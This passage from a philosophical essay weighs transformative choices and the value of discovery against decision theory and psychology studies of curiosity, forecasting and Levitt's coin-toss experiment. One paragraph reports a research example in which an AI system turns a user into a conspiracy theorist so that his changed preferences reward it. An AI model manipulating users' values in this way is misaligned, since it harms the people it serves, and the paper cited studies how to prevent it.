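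London and Mohseni call this refinement. A person takes an available act, such as sharing the orange, and divides it into more specific acts that she had not distinguished before. She does not know in advance how much she will value each of them. Write A for the original act, u₁ and u₂ for the utilities she will give the two specific versions once she has thought about them, and p₁ and p₂ for her credences that she will perform each one. London and Mohseni assume a reflection principle:

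U₀(A) = E[(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂) ÷ (p₁ + p₂)],

where U₀(A) is the utility she gives A before thinking. The principle requires her present valuation of the act to equal the average valuation she expects to have afterwards. She may expect to learn that some versions are better than others, but she may not expect that, on average, thinking will make the act look better or worse.

They then prove that refining the act she currently thinks best has strictly positive expected value, as long as she is unsure what she will conclude and thinking does not itself lower her utility. Because she is unsure, u₁ and u₂ are equal with probability 0. When they differ, the larger is greater than any average that gives weight to both. The expected value of the better version is therefore greater than the expected average, which by the reflection principle is U₀(A). She also keeps her other options, which cannot lower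 the expected value.

Suppose a woman values moving abroad at 6 and staying at home at 5. She has not considered whether she would prefer a city or a village, and without further thought she is equally likely to end up in either. If she thinks about it, she will conclude either that the city is worth 8 and the village 4, or the reverse. The average is 6 in both cases, but after thinking she can choose the one worth 8, so her expected gain is 2. In a less fortunate example, she might realize that she would dislike both, and she could then stay at home, which she values at 5.

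The result resembles Good's theorem on free information, but the gain comes from having more specific acts to choose between, so the decision-maker must be able to choose each of them. A prospective parent can divide "have a child" into having one now and having one in three years, or into giving birth and adopting. Distinguishing between a calm baby and one who never sleeps does not give her two more acts, because she cannot choose which to have.

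Thinking also takes time, and London and Mohseni extend the theorem to cover this. If each further refinement is expected to bring a smaller gain than the last, a person should continue until the next expected gain is less than the value of the time it would take. With expected gains of 2, 1 and 0.4, and time worth 0.5 for each refinement, she should refine twice, for an expected net gain of 2. The model also assumes that her decision to think further is not evidence about the options. This may be false. If a man finds, a week before his wedding, that he needs to think about whether to marry, that need may be evidence about whether he should.

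When discovery conflicts with a commitment, it can help to refine one's options by thinking of more specific acts. London and Mohseni prove that, if a person has two values that favour different acts, thinking may reveal a more specific act that is at least as good as the others by both values and better by one of them. She can then choose it without deciding how much each value should count. For example, a man who is curious about living abroad but has promised to nurse his father might realise that they could both spend the winter in Spain. Looking for such an act is useful advice for anyone who thinks that some values should never be traded against each other. But the theorem establishes little, because it assumes that such an act is possible and concludes only that she has some chance of finding it.

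### An unsuitable ranking, and a limit on the theorem

At one point in setting up their model, London and Mohseni define the best act as the one with the highest product of its utility and the person's credence that she will perform it. This is a poor way to choose, since she could end up choosing an act largely because she already expected to choose it. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she will stay at home, which is worth 5, and a 10 per cent chance that she will move, which is worth 6. The products are 4.5 and 0.6, so by this definition she should stay, although she thinks moving would be better.

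The definition would also undermine the reason for refining options. When she divides moving into two versions, its probability is divided too. If each version has a probability of 5 per cent, the product of probability and utility is only 0.4 even for the version worth 8, which is lower than the original 0.6. Thinking would appear to have made her options worse. The theorem avoids this problem because its statement and proof rank acts by utility alone, as anyone who uses the model should.

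The theorem also does not apply to transformative change, which London and Mohseni explicitly set aside. Their results depend on a person becoming more precise about commitments she already endorses. In the two-selves example, the woman now values the new life at 2 and knows that she will value it at 9 if she changes. Her present valuation is not the average of the ones she expects, so the reflection principle, which the proof assumes, does not hold. The theorem therefore gives her a reason to think carefully about what she cares about before deciding whether to have a child, but no reason to have a child in order to acquire better values.

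### Requiring every standpoint to agree

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, do model changes of this kind, for AI systems that can alter what their users want. In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects beforehand, but afterwards he wants to see as much conspiracy content as possible. If each moment is judged by Bob's values at that moment, converting him loses 100 once and then gains 100 at every later step, so the system should do it if the period is long enough. If only his initial values count and he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way even if he later has doubts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious. One of the objectives they propose themselves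 avoids weights by using a test called unambiguous desirability, which a course of action passes only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. For the woman who values staying at 8 and changing at 2, changing would fail this test even with a discovery value of 3, because it would still be worth only 5 to her present self. Discovery would have to be worth at least 6 to her before both selves could accept the change. The test protects her present values well, but any set of values she could come to have can rule out a course of action, including values she would consider corrupt. When the possible sets of values disagree sharply, as they do in Bob's case, doing nothing may be the only course that passes.

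## Laboratory experiments on curiosity and unfamiliar choices

A modeller can give discovery any value, so psychologists have tried to find out whether people act as if they value it. They usually offer people information that cannot improve any later choice, so that anyone who still wants it must have another reason. FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, in *The seductive lure of curiosity*, review experiments in which people paid for such information, risked electric shocks to get it, or asked for it even though it upset them.

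These experiments are good evidence of curiosity but weaker evidence of discovery value. A woman who opens an envelope to see whether she has won £5 or £10 learns which sum she won, but she already knows what it is like to have either. Someone who tastes durian for the first time learns what a new experience is like, and most of these experiments give people little chance to learn that kind of thing.

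### Pens that might give a shock

*The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) reports four experiments in which people could expose themselves to something unpleasant for no apparent benefit. In one, 54 students waiting for what they thought was the real study could pass the time by clicking pens supposedly left over from earlier research. Some students had five pens with red stickers, which they knew would give an electric shock, and five with green stickers, which they knew would not. Others had ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some contained batteries.

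According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, students who did not know which pens would give an electric shock clicked about five each, while students who knew clicked about three. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* reports that each group had 27 students and that those who did not know also got more shocks. Boredom alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups were waiting. But a bored student might click an unpredictable pen as a game, without caring much whether it gives a shock.

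The students who knew what each pen would do clicked about two red pens and one green one on average, and they could not have been doing so to find out which pens worked. Some may have wanted to know what the shock felt like, which would be a fairly pure case of discovery value. That motive is less plausible for students who clicked a second red pen, because they had already felt the shock.

In another of the experiments, students faced a screen with 48 buttons. Some buttons played running water, others played fingernails on a chalkboard, and those marked with a question mark were equally likely to play either. Students who saw mostly question marks clicked about 39 buttons, while those who saw mostly labelled buttons clicked about 28. The more buttons students clicked, the worse they felt afterwards. Most people already know both sounds, so students who clicked a question mark learned only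 which sound that button played.

Hsee and Ruan conclude that people have an inherent desire to resolve uncertainty and act on it even when they expect to suffer as a result. But in their online experiment with hidden pictures of insects, people who first had to predict how they would feel about their choice uncovered fewer pictures and were happier afterwards. Brief reflection apparently reduced their curiosity. However, the question about feelings may also have distracted them from what they wanted to know, so the lower number of pictures is not necessarily a more accurate measure of how much they valued the knowledge.

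### Repeating the insect experiment

Yagi, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2023) adapted the insect experiment in *Uncertainty drives exploration of negative information across younger and older adults*, which reports four studies with 407 people. In the first two, participants decided whether to look at a hidden picture of an animal for three seconds. Some labels named the animal, such as a mosquito. Others described it as something like a mosquito but not a mosquito, so participants knew roughly how unpleasant the picture would be but not what it would show. In the last two, they had to choose between two hidden pictures. Colours and simple faces showed how pleasant each would be, and in half the trials a question mark replaced the animals' names.

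| Study and participants | Unpleasant pictures viewed when named | Viewed when not named | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 35 students | 32% | 47% | 0.50 |
| 2: 48 students | 28% | 29% | No significant effect |
| 2: 48 older adults | 34% | 47% | 0.36 |
| 3: 48 students and 48 older adults | About 20% | 26% | 0.34 |
| 4: 180 adults aged 18 to 78, online | 23% | 29% | 0.25 |

The effect size d is the average difference divided by a measure of how much people vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so uncertainty had a small to medium effect in most of these groups. Yagi and colleagues detected no effect among the students in the second study. Even when people did not know which animal was hidden, they skipped unpleasant pictures more often than they looked at them.

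Uncertainty had no significant effect on interest in neutral or pleasant animals. In the first study, people looked at nearly 90 per cent of the neutral pictures anyway, which left little room for an increase. But in the fourth, they chose pleasant animals about 70 per cent of the time, whether or not they knew what they would see. The value of discovery should not depend on whether the thing discovered is unpleasant, so the results look more like a special interest in possible threats, such as the urge to find a spider after glimpsing it on the bedroom wall.

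### Two motives for looking at a prize

*Diverse motives for human curiosity* (Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment using lotteries for money. In each of 90 rounds, a participant saw two lotteries, one with a wide range of prizes and one with a narrow range. The computer drew a prize from each and added them together. The participant chose which one of the two prizes to see, but her choice had no effect on what she won. At the end, the experimenters paid her the total from one round picked at random.

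Suppose one lottery pays between 120 and 280 points and the other between 260 and 340. Someone who wants to know her total as precisely as possible should look at the first lottery's prize, because the unseen prize can then vary by only 80 points instead of 160. If she wants to enjoy good news, she should look at the second lottery's prize, which is almost certain to be larger. By varying the ranges and averages separately, Kobayashi and colleagues could estimate how strongly each motive affected each person.

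Of the 257 participants, 71 per cent had a statistically significant preference for the more uncertain prize, 72 per cent had one for the larger prize, and about half had both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect sizes for the whole group were 0.74 and 0.72. Fourteen people showed neither of these preferences nor the opposite of either. When 140 of the participants did the same task with losses, the effects fell to 0.57 and 0.36, and people tended to look at the smaller loss. In one group that faced losses before gains, the preference for better news was no longer significant.

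The preference for the larger prize is a wish to savour good news rather than discovery value. The preference for the more uncertain prize is closer to discovery value. Golman and Loewenstein's model allows for both motives.

Looking was free in this task. In a separate task, 90 participants could give up points to learn a prize early. The median price they were willing to pay was about 27 points, or roughly five US cents. So although nearly everyone shows this curiosity when looking is free, satisfying it may be worth very little to them.

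Here uncertainty attracted people to gains as well as losses, whereas in the animal studies it mattered only for unpleasant pictures. This may be because the prizes belonged to the participants, while nothing in their lives depended on which puppy or beetle they saw. In five studies consistent with this explanation, Kelly and Sharot (2021, *Individual differences in information-seeking*) found that people consider whether information would be useful, how it would make them feel, and whether it concerns something they often think about. A woman who has wondered for years whether to have a child may be very curious about parenthood partly because she has thought about it so much.

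### The horizon task

Offering useless information is one way to isolate curiosity. In 2014, Robert Wilson and colleagues instead used the horizon task to measure how much more people explore when they can apply what they learn. The task also separates deliberate exploration from choosing at random.

In ordinary bandit games, players return to machines that pay well, so the machines they know least about are usually those that paid badly. When a player tries one of these, it is hard to tell whether she is looking for information or has made a careless choice.

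In the horizon task, the computer dictates the first four plays on two machines. The player tries either each machine twice or one machine three times and the other once. She then chooses freely, either once or six times, and she knows in advance which. Wilson and colleagues focused on her first free choice because, until then, the computer has determined how much she knows about each machine.

Suppose one machine has paid 52, 48 and 50 points, and the other has paid 46 on its only play. With one choice left, the player has good reason to choose the first, which has averaged 50. With six left, she may try the other, because what she learns can guide her later choices. If players choose the less familiar machine more often with six choices left than with one, after allowing for the payouts they have seen, they are seeking information, which Wilson and colleagues call directed exploration.

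When the player has tried each machine twice, neither offers more information than the other, so if she picks the one that has paid less, she cannot be doing it to learn about a less familiar machine. Wilson and colleagues found that such choices also became more common when players had more turns left. They call this random exploration. It can be useful because it sometimes leads players to a machine they had wrongly judged to be worse.

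Comparing games of one choice with games of six isolates information value. A player who likes finding things out does so in both versions, so that liking cancels out when researchers subtract one result from the other. Discovery value could appear as a preference for the less familiar machine in the one-choice game. But many people dislike unknown odds, so someone could be quite curious about a machine and still avoid it, and researchers would see only the net result of the two attitudes.

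### Reasoning from similar experiences

The player can guess what a machine will pay because she has seen it pay before, but someone offered an unfamiliar food has to judge it from other foods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Zimmerman and Ullman (2020), who modelled how people reason about things they have never tried and concluded that people can make informed decisions about such things. Someone who has never eaten a yellow grape can use what she knows about green and red ones, or about other fruit if she has never eaten any grape.

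In a hypothetical example, someone who rates green grapes 7 and red grapes 8 might expect to rate a yellow grape about 7.5, give or take 1. If she has eaten only other fruits and rated them from 3 to 9, she might expect 6, give or take 3. She can choose in both cases, but her estimate gets less precise the less the grape resembles anything she has eaten.

The method depends on picking the right comparison. Someone who groups durian with tropical fruit will expect something like pineapple, while someone who has smelled it may group it with ripe cheese. Sarah Moss's problem about childbirth statistics arises here too, because a person may not know until afterwards which group her case belongs to.

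Paul could reply, as she did to Harman about caring for a sibling, that an experience is not transformative for someone who can work out what it is like from similar ones. According to the encyclopedia, some experiences, such as gaining a new sense, may be too unlike any others for anyone to do this. The yellow grape also illustrates a trade-off, since the easier an experience is to predict from familiar ones, the less it leaves to discover.

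### Predicting how one will feel

If people cannot imagine transformative experiences, they should be worse at predicting how such experiences will make them feel. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested this using studies of affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings. In a typical study, one group predicts how happy they will be after an event, and another reports how happy they are afterward. The predictions usually exaggerate the event's effect.

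Mathony and Messerli started with 84 studies that Levine and colleagues had collected for an earlier meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They classed an event as transformative if it met both of Paul's conditions, epistemic and personal, and as non-transformative if it met neither. They excluded studies that fit neither class, as well as the roughly 30 per cent of the total that asked about particular emotions instead of general happiness.

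This left 4 studies of transformative events, with 926 participants, and 44 of non-transformative ones, with 4,104. The average gap between predicted and actual happiness was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative events and 0.70 for the others, which was statistically equivalent within a margin of 0.24. Mathony and Messerli conclude that if affective forecasting is a fair measure of the ability Paul describes, her main argument is mistaken.

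On a poster about the project, Mathony and Messerli suggest two reasons for the result. The same biases may distort predictions about both kinds of event, and people may remember familiar experiences too poorly for the memories to help. Either explanation would be as discouraging about ordinary decisions as it is encouraging about transformative ones, because people in both groups of studies predicted their happiness badly.

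The comparison is much less certain than the equivalence test suggests. The test's degrees of freedom, about 2,367, indicate that it counted participants, not studies, as independent observations, even though everyone in a study faced much the same event and the same questions. The published figures imply that effects varied between studies by roughly 0.4, so an average from four studies could easily be wrong by 0.2. The margin for calling the two groups equivalent was only 0.1 on the same scale.

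Mathony and Messerli's division of events into transformative and non-transformative is also open to dispute. They give serious illness as an example of the first kind and a football match as an example of the second. People rarely choose to become ill, and Paul already accepts that some experiences are plainly bad whatever they are like. We would therefore learn little from good predictions about a disease about whether people can judge parenthood. For the non-transformative events, Mathony and Messerli say only that participants had probably been through similar ones before.

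Comparing group averages would miss part of Paul's problem even with many more studies. Suppose everyone expects parenthood to be worth 6, and it turns out to be worth 9 to half of them and 3 to the rest. The average prediction is right, but every individual is wrong by 3. Most of these studies compare one group's predictions with another group's experiences, so they cannot detect such errors.

Levine and colleagues argue that much of the gap comes from how researchers ask the questions. People predict how they will feel about the event, but researchers later ask them how they feel in general, when they may be thinking about something else. Mathony and Messerli reply that they need only the difference between the two classes, whatever causes the gap. This is reasonable if the questions were equally misleading in both classes, but one class has only four studies, so a single badly worded questionnaire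 could greatly affect the difference.

None of the predictions concerned discovery. Mathony and Messerli say they know of no studies of how well people forecast revelatory value. Such a study could ask people before an experience how glad they would be to have found out what it was like, then ask them again afterwards, with a separate question about whether they enjoyed it. This would test the suggestion that people know their own taste for discovery better than they know what their new life will be like.

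### From small choices to large ones

Nobody in these experiments had to break a promise or give up an ideal to learn something. A student who clicked a pen could assume that the university would not let it injure her, and anyone who regretted looking at a cockroach saw it for only three seconds. The experiments therefore measure curiosity against brief discomfort or a few cents. They don't show how much people would compromise their present commitments for discovery, and they give no reason to think that willingness to give up cents predicts willingness to give up commitments.

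Different measures of curiosity were only weakly related, if at all. Kobayashi and colleagues found at most a mild relation between how participants treated uncertainty in an ordinary gambling task and how they chose which prize to see. Among those who filled in questionnaires, scores for curiosity, sensation seeking and everyday risk-taking did not predict their choices about gains. Yagi and colleagues found no significant correlation either. In their studies, older adults described themselves as less adventurous than younger people did, but uncertainty drew them to unpleasant pictures at least as strongly as it drew younger people.

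The lack of these correlations might mean only that a short task measures individuals poorly, even if it shows a clear average effect. Still, it gives little reason to think that someone who clicks every pen is also more likely to emigrate or join the army.

In Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, Hsee asks whether scientists who study how to manipulate the human genome or build new weapons may be satisfying their curiosity without giving enough attention to the risks. The question is fair, but clicking pens is a poor model of such work, because scientists spend years on a project and have to justify it to other people, while the students acted on a passing urge. Just asking people to predict their feelings made them uncover fewer insects. If longer reflection has the same effect, impulsive curiosity will matter less in decisions people think about for months, such as whether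 to have a child.

However, a major decision also offers far more to discover, and a prospective parent's interest may grow as she thinks about having a child. The laboratory results do not show which effect is stronger.

Researchers could come closer to measuring discovery value without raising the stakes. They could ask people how much they expect to enjoy a familiar fruit and an unfamiliar one, then offer them one last chance to eat one of the two. If many chose the unfamiliar fruit despite expecting to enjoy it less, and people who had already tasted it did not make that choice, discovery would be the most likely explanation. Karni and Vierø's bets, which pay out whatever turns up if something undescribed happens, could extend the test to outcomes that nobody can describe in advance.

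Such an experiment would still not change people's values. Researchers cannot ethically assign people at random to become parents or emigrate, though the economist Steven Levitt came close to a real experiment on major changes by inviting people who were undecided to let a coin toss decide.

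## Field studies and surveys of people facing change

Researchers who study real changes usually have to compare people who made different choices, and those people often differed before they chose. A woman who leaves a dull job may be happier a year later because she was confident to begin with. Levitt avoided this problem by finding people who could not decide and randomly encouraging each of them toward one option.

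### Letting a coin decide

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) describes a website he opened in January 2013 for people struggling with a decision. Visitors picked a question, such as whether to quit their job, rated their happiness and said how likely they were to make the change. The site then tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long. Levitt surveyed participants two months and six months later. About 30 per cent of them also named a friend or relative, whom he surveyed separately.

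Over roughly a year, visitors made 22,511 usable coin tosses. About 8,000 of these concerned decisions outside raters judged important, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about ending a relationship and 415 about having a child.

Nobody had to obey the coin, but some people did. In the important decisions, people who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than people who got tails. To estimate what the change did to their happiness, Levitt used the formula

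effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

Suppose that 48 out of 100 people quit their jobs after heads and 37 out of 100 after tails. The coin then changed the decisions of 11 people in every 100. If the heads group is 0.24 points happier on average, and the coin affected happiness only through those 11 decisions, then quitting made those 11 people happier by an average of 0.24 ÷ 0.11, or about 2.2 points.

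Levitt's estimate for important decisions was 2.15 points after six months. After two months it was only 0.55, too small to distinguish from no effect. His 2016 working paper gives the scale as 1 to 10. He sometimes calls it a seven-point scale in the published article, but that must be a slip, since some average ratings are above 7. The table gives the six-month results, with 95 per cent ranges calculated from his standard errors.

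| Decision | Extra chance of changing after heads | Estimated effect on happiness | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 11 points | +2.15 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| All less important decisions | 30 points | −0.08 | −0.5 to 0.3 |
| Quitting a job | 7 points | +5.20 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| Ending a relationship | 16 points | +2.70 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| Going back to school | 13 points | +0.01 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
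| Having a child | 19 points | −0.45 | −3.0 to 2.1 |

The figures for single decisions are very imprecise. The top of the range for quitting a job exceeds 9 points, the largest possible rise on a scale from 1 to 10. The result for having a child barely reflects parenthood, because a couple who conceived after the toss would still have been expecting the baby at the six-month survey.

### Who answered, and how truthfully

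The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many already followed Levitt's work. They were probably more willing than most people to let a coin decide, so the coin likely influenced their choices more than it would influence other people's. It is less clear how the makeup of the sample affects the estimate for happiness.

Many participants also dropped out. The six-month results for important decisions come from 2,874 people, although some of the others had no chance to reply because the study ended before their second survey was due. Levitt used the friends' answers to check for bias in who replied. Of the people whose friends said they had followed the coin, 75 per cent returned the six-month survey, compared with 68 per cent of those whose friends said they had not. He calculates that this difference could account for a quarter or more of the coin's apparent effect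 on important decisions at six months.

The happiness estimate would be badly wrong if people who got heads tended to reply when they were happy and people who got tails tended to reply when they were unhappy. Levitt found no sign of this in the important decisions. But he had only about 100 to 150 people in each of the groups he compared at six months, so he could have missed a moderate bias.

Participants might also have exaggerated their happiness to justify a painful change, but their friends' ratings are some evidence against this. In 323 cases where both participant and friend replied at six months, participants who had made an important change rated themselves 1.34 points happier than those who had not, and friends rated them 1.41 points happier. This comparison does not use the results of the coin toss, so it does not show that the change caused the difference. When Levitt tried to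 use the friends' ratings to check the causal estimate, the results were too imprecise to help.

The formula also assumes that the coin had no other effect on happiness. A woman who hates her job might feel worse simply because the coin landed on "stay". Dividing by 0.11 multiplies any such effect by about nine, so a direct boost of only 0.05 points from heads would add 0.45 to the estimate.

### Undecided people are a special case

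Levitt argues that people who are truly undecided should, on average, do equally well whichever option they choose. In his study, those who made the change did better, so he concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes.

Levitt's estimate applies only to people whose decision the coin toss could change. A happily married man would never have visited the site to ask about leaving his wife, and Levitt accepts that a divorce might devastate such a man. Most visitors would have made the same decision whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the study cannot show how the other choice would have affected them.

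Visitors may also have been people who had put off obvious changes for too long, and so had more to gain than most. Levitt doubts this because he thinks such people would have been clearly happier within two months. But his two-month estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.5, so it is only weak evidence against this.

A gain in happiness does not prove that the hesitation was a mistake, either. A man may know that he would be happier if he quit his job, but hesitate because his father lives on his wages. If the coin toss leads him to quit, the survey will record his happiness but not his father's hardship. Levitt regards his finding as inconsistent with expected utility theory, but that is true only if people's utilities depend on happiness alone, and people with strong present commitments often value much else.

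The study gives even less support to the idea that discovery caused the gain. The clearest gains came from quitting jobs and ending relationships, and a person can be relieved to leave a bad boss without discovering anything. Going back to school offers more to discover, but its estimated effect was close to zero, with a range wide enough to include a large benefit. Levitt did not ask people whether they were glad to have found out what their new lives were like. His happiness ratings could not measure the value of discovery, because that value does not depend on whether the new life proves good.

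### How many people want an interesting life

Surveys of psychological richness, which Besser and Oishi defend as part of a good life, come closer to covering discovery. In *A psychologically rich life* (2022), Oishi and Westgate emphasize interesting, varied experiences that change a person's perspective.

The researchers asked people to rate their own lives and compared the answers with ratings by others who knew them. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Psychologically Rich Life*, a summary of the project, reports that the two sets of ratings agreed reliably, and that richness was statistically distinguishable both from life satisfaction and pleasant feelings and from meaning, purpose and growth. So people can call their lives interesting without simply meaning that they have been happy or worthwhile.

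The team then asked people in the United States, Germany, Norway, Portugal, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and Angola to choose between a happy life, a meaningful life and a psychologically rich one. Between 6.7 and 16.8 per cent chose the psychologically rich life, depending on the country.

This kind of choice shows only what each person puts first. Someone who wants happiness but would give up a little of it for an interesting life counts the same as someone who has no interest in richness at all. Many people may therefore have a modest taste for new experience despite the low figures. The respondents who ticked "rich" also did not have to live with the result.

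The figures were higher when people were asked about regrets. About a third said that undoing their biggest regret would have made their lives psychologically richer. Scientific American reports that in Korea 35 per cent said this, while 27.6 per cent said their lives would have been happier and 37.4 per cent said more meaningful. One respondent regretted not taking a four-year degree and felt they had missed some interesting experiences.

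These answers suggest that many people feel the loss of experiences they never had. But people can easily idealize a life they didn't live, because they can leave out the boredom and money problems. The respondents were also judging what would have made their lives richer, and a person can believe another path would have been more interesting and still be glad she stayed to look after her family.

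According to The Psychologist, Oishi and Westgate accept that happiness, meaning and richness overlap, that a good life may have other components, and that richness needs much more research. Many small experiences can make a life rich, so the respondents who chose richness were not necessarily choosing anything irreversible.

### Expecting to stay the same

People who refuse an unknown life to protect their values assume that those values would otherwise last. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) report evidence that people are too confident of this. They recruited most of their 19,000 participants, aged 18 to 68, through the website of a French television programme about happiness.

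In the study of values, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten basic values, such as success, security and hedonism. Quoidbach and colleagues then asked some of them to answer as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest to answer as they thought they would in ten years. They compared the change that people of each age predicted with the change that people ten years older remembered. For example, they compared the change 30-year-olds expected by 40 with the change 40-year-olds remembered since 30.

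People expected their values to change less than the older group remembered theirs changing. This gap was smaller among older participants but still present among those over 50. Quoidbach and colleagues found a similar pattern for preferences, such as favourite foods and hobbies. They also found a gap for personality, but it was about the same size at every age.

The forecasts and the memories came from different people, which is an obvious weakness. The 40-year-olds might have exaggerated how much they had changed. They had also lived through a different decade, so even perfect memories would not show how much the 30-year-olds would change. Jarrett (2013), in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, complained that the studies had no data on how much the participants actually changed.

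Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to address this with a separate American survey that tested the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about a decade apart. They measured agreement between earlier and later ratings, with 1 meaning no change. Agreement was 0.52 in the American survey, 0.51 between their own participants' present and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between present and predicted ones. By this measure, their participants remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little. But the check compared different people who took different tests, and it covered only personality. People may find it harder to remember how much they valued security ten years ago than how talkative they were.

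In another objection, which Berreby reported on the website Big Think, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg argued that a person can expect to change without being able to say how. Suppose each of her five favourite things has a 30 per cent chance of changing over the decade. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, yet the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Similarly, if she thinks a value is as likely to grow as to fade, her best single guess may be that it will keep its present strength, even if she expects it to change.

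Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated Ellenberg's objection. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person over the past ten years, or how much they would change over the next ten, and the predicted change was again smaller than the reported change. This answers the objection for change in general, but not for values in particular.

Later, Harris and Busseri (2019) surveyed the same 2,390 American adults three times, about nine years apart, and compared the life satisfaction people had expected with what they later reported. Busseri and Harris (2020) summarize the result as showing that most people had been accurate or had expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) disputed this conclusion in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, and Busseri and Harris defended it. Either way, satisfaction is a poor substitute for values,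 because a woman can be equally satisfied at 30 and 40 although she cares about quite different things.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* is more relevant, because it covered values as well as personality and performance. On average, participants underestimated how much they would change and, afterwards, how much they had changed. They were especially likely to overlook changes for the worse. If memory works the same way over ten years, the older people in the 2013 studies had changed more than they reported, and the younger people's forecasts were even less accurate than those studies suggested. The illusion may not be equally strong everywhere. Haas and Omura compared about 5,000 middle-aged people in Japan and the United States and found cultural differences in how susceptible they were to it, according to *The Psychologist*.

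None of this research followed people through a chosen transformative experience, but it is relevant to deciding whether to have one. Someone who turns down parenthood to keep her present values will probably not keep all of them, because ten more years of childless life will change her too. She should compare the changes each option is likely to bring. Some options could still change her much more than others. Becoming a vampire, for example, could change her far more than ten ordinary years would.

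People may also pay too much to satisfy tastes that will not last. Quoidbach and colleagues asked 170 people what they would pay to see a band. Those asked about their current favourite band said they would pay an average of $129 now to see it in ten years, while those asked about their favourite band from ten years ago said they would pay an average of $80 to see it the following week. Some of the gap may be because the older bands were past their best. But a liking for a band is a conditional preference, and it makes little sense to pay today for a future concert that one may no longer want to see.

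### Which changes feel like a loss of self

In *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, Molouki and Bartels (2017) reported five studies of how people think about changes they might go through. Participants thought improvements would disrupt their sense of being the same person less than changes for the worse would. They also thought moral qualities and personality were harder to change than memories or preferences.

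Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, also found that participants judged some changes to be deeper than others. Participants thought that losing memories or a widely shared moral belief, such as one about murder, would change a person's identity more than a change in preferences would. This roughly matches Parfit's distinction between ideals and conditional preferences. Most people would probably think the young Russian changed more by losing his socialism than by losing his taste for cabbage.

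Molouki and Bartels found that both unspecified changes and changes for the worse seemed more disruptive than improvements. Changes that people expected and wanted seemed less disruptive than others. A person who accepts a transformative experience to find out who she will become wants to change, but she cannot expect any particular change. If these findings apply to her, the change should seem less disruptive because she wants it, but more disruptive because she doesn't know what it will be.

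A person imagining her future has to judge improvement by her present standards, and the longitudinal study suggests that she will tend to overlook the ways she might get worse. She may therefore feel safe about a change partly because she has pictured only the parts she would like.

These studies describe which changes people find threatening, and those are not always the changes they have reason to resist. The violent gang member in McQueen's discussion might well feel that becoming gentle would destroy who he is. But someone who had come to expect a gradual loss of kindness could find it natural.

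### When the change alters the judge

Two months after the coin toss, Levitt asked participants whether they had made the correct decision. He scored the answers 1 for correct, 0 for wrong and 0.5 for anything else. For important decisions, he estimated that making the change raised the score by 0.46, but he found no clear evidence at that point that it had made people happier.

A person may approve of a change because she has learned that the new life is better than she thought, because the change gave her new standards, or because regret would be painful. Levitt's coin toss addresses the problem that people who choose to change differ from people who do not, but it cannot separate these reasons for approval. A change that alters people's standards will do so whether they chose it freely or followed a coin toss. Even if researchers could assign people to become vampires at random, the vampires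 might all approve, as Paul supposes, and those who stayed human might be equally pleased.

Suppose a woman thinks a new life is equally likely to be good or bad by her present standards. She believes 95 per cent of people like her would approve of it afterwards if it were good, and 85 per cent if it were bad, because living it tends to change their minds. If one of them says he approves, her credence that it is good should rise from 0.5 to only 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or about 0.53. If he says he regrets it, her credence should fall to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15), or 0.25. Even if everyone answers honestly, a single regret is far more informative than a single endorsement. She should therefore look especially for people who disliked the new life after giving it a proper try, though some of them may be hard to find.

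She can also ask for facts instead of verdicts. A new father can tell her how often he sees his friends, whether he still writes, and whether he kept his promise to visit his mother, and she can judge the answers by her own standards. If he says he no longer misses writing, she learns that the change would probably not make her miserable, but giving up writing could still be a loss, especially if writing is an ideal for her rather than a conditional preference.

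Friends can help judge whether a change was good because it has usually altered their standards less than those of the person who made it. But friends also have their own standards and may resent losing the person's company. In his study, Levitt asked friends how happy the participants were but not whether they had chosen well, and he writes that he regrets the omission.
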